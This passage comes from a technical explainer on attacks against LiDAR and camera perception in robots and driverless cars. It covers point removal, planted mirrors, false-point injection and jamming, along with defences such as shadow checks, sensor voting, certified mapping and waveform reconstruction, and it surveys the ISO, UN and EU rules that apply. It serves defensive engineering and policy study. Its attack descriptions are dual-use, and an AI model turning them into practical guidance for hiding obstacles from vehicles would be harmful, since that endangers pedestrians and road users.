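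In 7,480 street scenes, the method found 98.4% of 10,426 labelled objects. Its false positive rate was 11.9%, but many of the false positives were road dividers and traffic-light posts, which a car should avoid too. Speed is a bigger problem, because each scene took 36.5 seconds to process and a LiDAR may complete 365 scans in that time. The team simulated attacks only by deleting an object's label, which left its points and shadow intact.

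A real removal attack deletes the object's points. When Cao and colleagues removed every point from 80 pedestrians and vehicles, the method detected none of the attacks, because it needs some points in front of the shadow. They then changed the method to flag any large shadow that no detected object could have cast. This version caught 91.2% of the attacks but raised a false alarm in 17.5% of normal scenes.

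Their simpler check for directions missing from the scan worked better. It flags any horizontal gap of more than one degree, and it caught all 3,000 simulated attacks. It raised false alarms on only 0.02% of normal scans, but that is still about seven an hour at ten scans a second.

Neither check is likely to detect false ground. A mirror that reflects the road fills the space behind it with points, leaving no gap or shadow. High-frequency removal fills the gap with random points.

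An attacker can use a shadow check to hide a real object by putting false points in the object's shadow, which makes the object look fake. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020), an earlier system by Hau and other colleagues, detects fake objects with 94% accuracy and includes a classifier that recognises this trick. To defeat the classifier, an attacker would have needed at least 200 false points, about the most researchers could inject at the time. The 2026 benchmark *ATLAS* simulates injections of up to 1,000 points.

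A planner should never mark an object's cells as free just because the object failed a shadow check. It can mark them as unknown and slow the robot down while the robot collects more readings.

### When sensors disagree

Suppose the laser detects the chair but the camera labels the same spot as floor. If the camera's confidence is high enough, the occupancy-grid formula described earlier can mark the spot as free despite the laser reading. To avoid this, a planner can keep a separate map for each sensor and treat a cell as occupied if it is marked occupied in any of them.

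The table compares this with stricter rules, using the earlier example of sensors that each detect 95% of obstacles and give false alarms in 1% of empty scenes. It assumes that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms | Missed if an attack blinds one sensor | False alarms if an attack shows one sensor a phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two must report it | 9.75% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
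| Either of two is enough | 0.25% | 1.99% | 5% | 100% |
| Two of three must report it | 0.7% | 0.03% | 9.75% | 1.99% |

Accepting an obstacle report from either sensor nearly eliminates missed obstacles, but at ten readings a second, a false alarm rate of 1.99% produces a false alarm about every five seconds. It also lets an attacker stop the robot by fooling only the more vulnerable sensor. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes an attack that used only 20 false points to make a detector report a fake car 89% of the time. A third sensor is a good compromise if the robot can carry one.

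The planner can also respond in stages. If only one sensor reports an obstacle 10 metres ahead, a car can treat that spot as unknown and slow to 30 km/h. It then has to keep slowing as it gets closer, unless new readings settle the conflict.

These rules require each sensor to reach its own conclusion, but many systems combine the data earlier. Cao and colleagues tested two such fusion networks by removing LiDAR points without altering the camera images. With an attack 4 degrees wide, Frustum-ConvNet's detection rate for pedestrians fell from 73% to 4%, and AVOD's fell from 80% to 4%. Frustum-ConvNet finds candidates in the camera image but needs laser points to place them in 3D, so it can miss a pedestrian who is plainly visible to the camera.

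### One attack on several sensors

The 0.25% in the table is too optimistic if one attack can exploit a weakness that the sensors share. According to *Agent-OBJ* (2026), a single physically plausible 3D object can degrade both a camera detector and a camera-LiDAR detector. Hau and colleagues cite work in which adversarial training of the fusion model did little to stop earlier objects of this kind. Zhang, Li and colleagues also warn that an attacker can target several sensors at once in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023). They propose comparing a vehicle's LiDAR scans with those of neighbouring vehicles.

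Objects that evade both cameras and lidar fool the networks that recognise objects, but they are solid and still return laser pulses, so software that looks only for points above the ground could detect them. A mirror is harder to deal with because it makes the distance measurement itself wrong, and a camera facing it records a reflection. An ultrasonic sensor or a contact bumper would still detect the glass.

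### Independent safety layers

Bansal and colleagues add a simple geometric check to Baidu's Apollo driving software. The check works up each column of laser points from the ground, following the line from one point to the next. This line is nearly level on a flat road but turns sharply upwards at the foot of an obstacle, so the check marks an obstacle where the angle changes by more than 10 degrees.

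The check doesn't classify what it finds, so it avoids one kind of failure. According to Bansal and colleagues' summary of the fatal Uber crash, the system ignored the pedestrian because it kept changing her classification.

If the check finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed, and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop, the safety layer overrides Apollo and brakes. The geometry is simple enough for the team to prove how tall an obstacle must be for the check to detect it at each distance. Together with the speed limit, this guarantees that the car avoids any stationary obstacle above a specified height, as long as the proof's assumptions about the sensor and the road hold.

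The team tested the check on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, in which 7,565 obstacles posed a collision risk. It detected 7,402, or 97.8%. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the obstacle and 10 to the software splitting an obstacle into pieces. If those explanations are right, the check missed no obstacles, but the team was evaluating its own method.

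This layer is a good defence when a detector misses an obstacle whose points are all in the scan. It is much weaker against an attack on the LiDAR, because removed points or false ground would also cause errors in the check. The check detects things that rise above the ground, so a robot near a descending staircase needs another safeguard.

The separate safety scanner mentioned earlier, a hardware safety layer on a warehouse robot, monitors a zone around the robot and stops the motors if anything enters it, regardless of what the navigation map contains. The zone must be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance.

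A contact bumper works without a view of the obstacle, but it limits the robot's speed. Suppose a bumper can be pushed in by 5 centimetres, its switch stops the motors within 0.02 seconds, and the robot then brakes at 3 m/s². By the formula above, the robot must travel slower than about 0.5 metres per second to stop before its rigid body hits the obstacle. This is fast enough for a home robot. At 1.5 metres per second, the bumper would have to be pushed in by about 40 centimetres.

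### Letting free space expire

Even correctly measured free space can end up in the wrong place on the map as the robot's position estimate drifts. Agrawal, Kim and colleagues (2025) address this in *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* by shrinking the free space a little with every camera frame.

One version of their map stores the distance $D(p)$ from each point $p$ to the nearest obstacle. After each frame, the software subtracts the largest error $e(p)$ that the robot's latest movement could have introduced at that point:

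$$D_{\text{new}}(p) = D_{\text{old}}(p) - e(p).$$

If the error is one millimetre per frame at 30 frames a second, a point 60 centimetres from the nearest obstacle becomes unknown after 20 seconds unless the camera measures it again. Distant areas become unknown sooner because a small error in the robot's heading shifts them farther. The team shrinks free space instead of enlarging obstacles because obstacles that kept growing could eventually fill the map.

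The table gives averages over eight simulated rooms for the distance map and for a second version that builds free space from convex blocks. "False free" is the share of the true obstacle surface that lies inside space marked as free. The simple forgetting rule drops blocks older than two seconds in the block version, and parts more than three metres away in the distance map.

| Treatment of old free space | Blocks: false free | Blocks: free volume | Distance map: false free | Distance map: free volume |
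|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 13.2% | 41.8 m³ | 49.5% | 72.5 m³ |
| Simple forgetting | 0.31% | 7.7 m³ | 16.8% | 36.1 m³ |
| Certified shrinking | 0.001% | 5.8 m³ | 0.41% | 10.3 m³ |

Certified shrinking gives up about 86% of the free volume in both versions. In the block map, simple forgetting alone gives up most of that volume and removes most of the errors. Shrinking then gives up a quarter of the remaining free volume but makes the errors about 250 times rarer. In the distance map, most of the larger remaining errors were near thin structures such as chair legs and plant leaves, where the raw depth data was inconsistent.

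The team also tested the distance map on a real rover, which an operator drove through a narrow tunnel and then reversed back without a rear view. With the ordinary map, the rover hit an obstacle while the map showed it in the middle of the free space. With the certified map, software that simulated each command half a second ahead stopped the rover 15 centimetres before the obstacle, but the rover did not get through the tunnel.

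The guarantee depends on a correct limit on the position error. Current localisation software doesn't report the error from one frame to the next, so the team had to estimate it. An attacker who shifts the position estimate with false laser points could push the error past the limit without being detected. The method also assumes that the camera detects every obstacle in its view, so the guarantee doesn't cover glass.

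### Moving to get another view

If a robot is unsure whether an area is clear, it can move and measure the area from somewhere else. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a system to do this when an adversarial patch might be in view. The system combines successive images and learns by trial and error which camera movements reduce its mistakes and uncertainty. It cut attack success rates by 95% across face recognition, object recognition and object detection for driving, and the team reports that it also worked against adaptive attacks. The 95% reduction may not carry over to free-space maps, which were not among the tasks.

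A second viewpoint should also help with free space, because many deceptions depend on the viewing angle. Moving 30 centimetres sideways changes the angle to a chair two metres away by about 8.5 degrees, which may be enough for a laser to detect a pane of glass or for camera images to show that a painted corridor is flat. The robot has to make this move within space it has already verified. It also has to look again even when it is not uncertain, because otherwise it would drive straight at a wall that it confidently labels as road.

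Huang and colleagues used movement to correct the opposite error, false obstacles. Their robot picks new viewpoints anywhere in the free space it can reach, including areas it has already mapped, and clears a false obstacle when a later view shows free space there. These changes raised VLFM's success rate with estimated depth from 10.8% to 61.7%.

However, two "free" readings in a row are enough to clear even the best-established obstacle from their map, compared with nine in the grid described earlier. This helps the robot escape from false obstacles but would also help an attacker hide real ones. But if the robot tries to drive forwards and can't, it marks the spot as blocked, and no camera reading can clear that mark.

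### Recovering a jammed scan

Changing position does little against an attacker who keeps the laser aimed at the LiDAR. A high-frequency removal attack makes the point cloud useless, but the true echoes still reach the sensor. A LiDAR records the strength of the returning light over time, picks out a strong peak and normally discards the rest. During an attack, it usually picks a false pulse and discards the true echo.

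In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) use a network called PULSAR-Net to recover the true echoes from a jammed LiDAR. Modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once in slightly different directions. The attacker's beam is wide enough to hit all the receivers, so the false pulses appear at the same moments in every recording, while true echoes arrive at different times depending on what each laser hit. PULSAR-Net learns to identify and remove the false pulses.

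In simulated attacks on LiDARs that fired at least four lasers at once, the network put 83–90% of points within half a metre of their original positions. Without it, only about 3% were that close. The team then attacked a real LiDAR that a manufacturer had helped them modify to output the full recordings. A detector using the reconstructed points found 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. The team had no attack-free recordings of the same drives, so the detector may have missed some of the remaining 27% even without an attack.

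PULSAR-Net processes about 32 scans a second on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for driving, but it can't be added to a LiDAR that outputs only finished points. PULSAR-Net's errors could also create false free space. If it overestimates the distance to a pedestrian by several metres, the ray to the reconstructed point clears the cells where the pedestrian is standing. A cautious planner would let reconstructed points add obstacles to the map but not clear any.

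## What do safety and security rules require?

Manufacturers can leave out most of the safeguards described above unless a contract or a law requires them. The main rules for cars and mobile robots require manufacturers to look for hazards and justify the risk that remains, but none sets a maximum rate of false free space or prescribes a test in which somebody tries to fool the perception system. The cause of an error largely determines which rule applies.

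### Separate standards for faults, limitations and attacks

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary, but customers can demand compliance and regulators often accept it as evidence of good practice. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, such as a broken LiDAR receiver or a software bug that deletes points. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily people could avoid it. The standard sets stricter requirements for hazards with higher ratings.

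ISO 21448 applies when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a LiDAR might measure the wall behind a glass door, and the vehicle then drives into the door. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI, including errors that come from training data, such as a perception network missing thin poles because it was trained on few examples of them.

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. It requires engineers to list possible attacks, estimate the harm and feasibility of each, and decide which risks to reduce and which to accept. An attack is more feasible if it needs little time, expertise or special equipment.

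UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity management compulsory in countries that apply it. To get a vehicle type approved there, the manufacturer has to show that it has assessed the type's cybersecurity risks and tested its protections. The regulation leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer.

### Who is responsible for a hidden pallet?

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 60 km/h towards a pallet that has fallen onto the road just beyond a bend. A roadside mirror blocks the LiDAR's view of the pallet and reflects empty road, so the map shows free space where the pallet lies. The pallet comes into view when the car is 25 metres away. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, the car needs 31 metres to stop, so it hits the pallet at about 32 km/h.

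This example is invented, and the mirror experiments described earlier hid a cone only from a parked car. The table shows which standard applies to each cause of the error.

| Cause | Main standard | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody left a mirrored wardrobe out for collection | ISO 21448 | How many unusual objects the manufacturer should have foreseen |
| Somebody placed the mirror to hide the pallet | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 | Whether this is a cyberattack if nobody touched the car or its data |
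| The mirror was harmless, but a faulty LiDAR lost the pallet's echoes | ISO 26262 | Little, if the car's records reveal the fault |
| The LiDAR measured the pallet, but a network ignored it | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Whether better training data would have prevented the error |

In the first two rows, the LiDAR receives the same light. The cases differ only in the intention of the person who left the mirror, which investigators may never establish. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a safety team could treat planted mirrors as the security team's responsibility. A security team used to protecting software and networks could regard a mirror as an ordinary limitation of LiDAR.

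UN Regulation No. 155 probably covers a mirror planted to deceive a LiDAR. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, and a mirror does much the same to a LiDAR. However, the magnet involves tampering with the vehicle itself, and a manufacturer could argue that changing the vehicle's surroundings is different.

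Even if the regulation applies, the manufacturer doesn't have to make the car immune to mirrors. A mirror is cheap and needs no expertise, so the attack should score as more feasible than one using a laser that has to track a moving car. The manufacturer could still accept the risk if it can justify doing so. Analysing both kinds of mirror together would make sense, because slowing down before the bend protects against either.

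Responsibility also depends on whether the car has a driver. Under UN rules on driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, such systems only assist, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle and would be expected to watch for the pallet. With a fully automated system, the manufacturer can't rely on a driver to do this. None of these standards determines who pays for the damage, which could involve the manufacturer, the LiDAR supplier and whoever left the mirror.

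### The new UN rules on automated driving

A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement that lets countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

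As of December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. It is due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than one-fifth of the agreement's parties do so.

The global text relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, manufacturers would also need an audited safety management system and would have to combine simulation with track and real-world tests. After launch, they would have to monitor their vehicles and report safety problems.

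The draft would require the automated driving system (ADS) to detect and respond to objects relevant to its driving, and it states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". These duties would apply no matter what had hidden the pallet, which would help close the gap between the safety and security standards. But Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. A manufacturer could argue that pallets hidden by mirrors are too rare to make the risk unreasonable.

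Authorities could respond by asking for more tests, including tests with mirrors or patches, but the draft doesn't prescribe any. The draft would also require vehicles to record safety-related data. This could help investigators tell whether a LiDAR was broken or fooled by a mirror, if the recording includes enough of the original sensor data. A list of detected objects would show only that the vehicle didn't detect the pallet.

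The text may become more specific. The UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations. China's representative said the country's national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

The United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving in March 2026, according to Sidley. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the general federal safety standards. These standards must be specific and objective, so a numerical test fits US law more naturally than a safety case. NHTSA invited comments on the UN draft, and on how the US position might relate to future domestic rules, in its *Notice and Request for Comment*. Sidley considered it almost certain that the United States would not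 copy the UN text into its regulations. Even without a specific rule, NHTSA can act through the recalls and investigations described earlier.

The EU already has binding approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

### Driverless trucks and their scanners

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as automated forklifts and warehouse carts. It requires each truck to detect people in its path across the full width of the truck and its load, and to stop before a rigid part hits a person standing still.

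Testers use two cylinders to check that the truck detects people. One is 20 centimetres in diameter and 60 centimetres long and lies on the floor like a person who has fallen. The other is 7 centimetres in diameter and 40 centimetres tall and stands upright like a leg. A scanner with a horizontal beam must therefore scan less than 20 centimetres above the floor to detect the first cylinder. These requirements specify the size of objects the truck must detect, but they don't limit how often its navigation map may show false free space.

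Safety-certified laser scanners also go through laboratory tests with dark, bright and highly reflective targets. Some tests add interference, such as strong lamps or a second scanner of the same model. These tests are useful because warehouses contain black trousers, reflective vests and other trucks. But the interference represents accidental sources, and an attacker would look for a timing or angle that the laboratory didn't try.

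Certification works this way partly because random failures have a measurable rate. If a scanner has one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, a truck that runs 4,000 hours a year would have one about every 250 years. Attacks have no comparable rate, because their frequency depends on who can enter the building and what they want. A mirror that misleads the scanner from one angle may do so every time the truck comes down that aisle.

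Certification based on ordinary targets is reasonable for a locked warehouse where everyone is an employee, but less so for a hospital or a shop, where anybody can leave an object in a corridor.

Service robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482:2014, which was still current in mid-2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists its replacement as a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition covers personal and commercial robots and considers physical contact with people. An earlier draft, described in CEN's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for service robots in road traffic. A delivery robot that follows the standard in a lobby might therefore need other rules to cross a street.

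### The EU's machinery law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding and is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers warehouse robots but not motor vehicles. It also excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directives, so it would usually not apply to a robot vacuum cleaner.

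The regulation requires a protective device to stop the moving parts, or keep them from starting, if one of its components fails. This requirement doesn't cover a mirror that makes an aisle look empty to the scanner, because no component has failed. A more relevant provision requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate. That could include a planted mirror, but manufacturers and authorities may disagree about which attacks are foreseeable.

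The regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A robot that mistakes a staircase for floor could leave that space. For software-based safety systems of this kind, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The instructions for autonomous mobile machines must describe the intended travel and working areas and the danger zones.

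### The AI Act's duty to resist attacks

The EU's AI Act comes closest to naming the attacks in this field. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors, faults and attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. The European Commission's *Article 15* calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". It lists backup or fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but sets no maximum error rate or test method.

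Most machines discussed here will not have to meet Article 15 directly. In July 2026, the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk AI and moved machinery to the group of products regulated by sectoral law, which already included cars. The change for machinery was long contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a report from KAN, a German occupational-safety body.

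| | Car | Warehouse robot | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Excluded | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Usually excluded |
| Article 15 | Not directly | Not directly | From 2 August 2028, if the AI is high-risk |
| Equivalent AI requirements | To follow in vehicle law | To apply through the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 | Not needed if Article 15 applies |

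The Omnibus may also narrow what counts as high-risk. AI built into a product is generally high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment. Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for automation, convenience or better performance.

A robot maker could argue that its free-space network only plans efficient routes, because a separate scanner protects people. This argument is good if the scanner can detect every important hazard, but much weaker if its beam passes over the edge of a loading dock, because the network may then be the only thing that keeps the robot from falling.

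The Cyber Resilience Act governs the security of products with digital elements. Complying with it can also count as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity duties, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. If an assessment under the act focused on software updates and network access, a manufacturer could pass without testing its system against adversarial patches or mirrors.

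Technical standards could make Article 15 more demanding. The article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the law's terms with machine-learning research to inform that work. The Omnibus cites delays in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the duties.

Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use but doesn't specify a metric. A provider could therefore declare a high mIoU without revealing how often the system marks occupied space as free.
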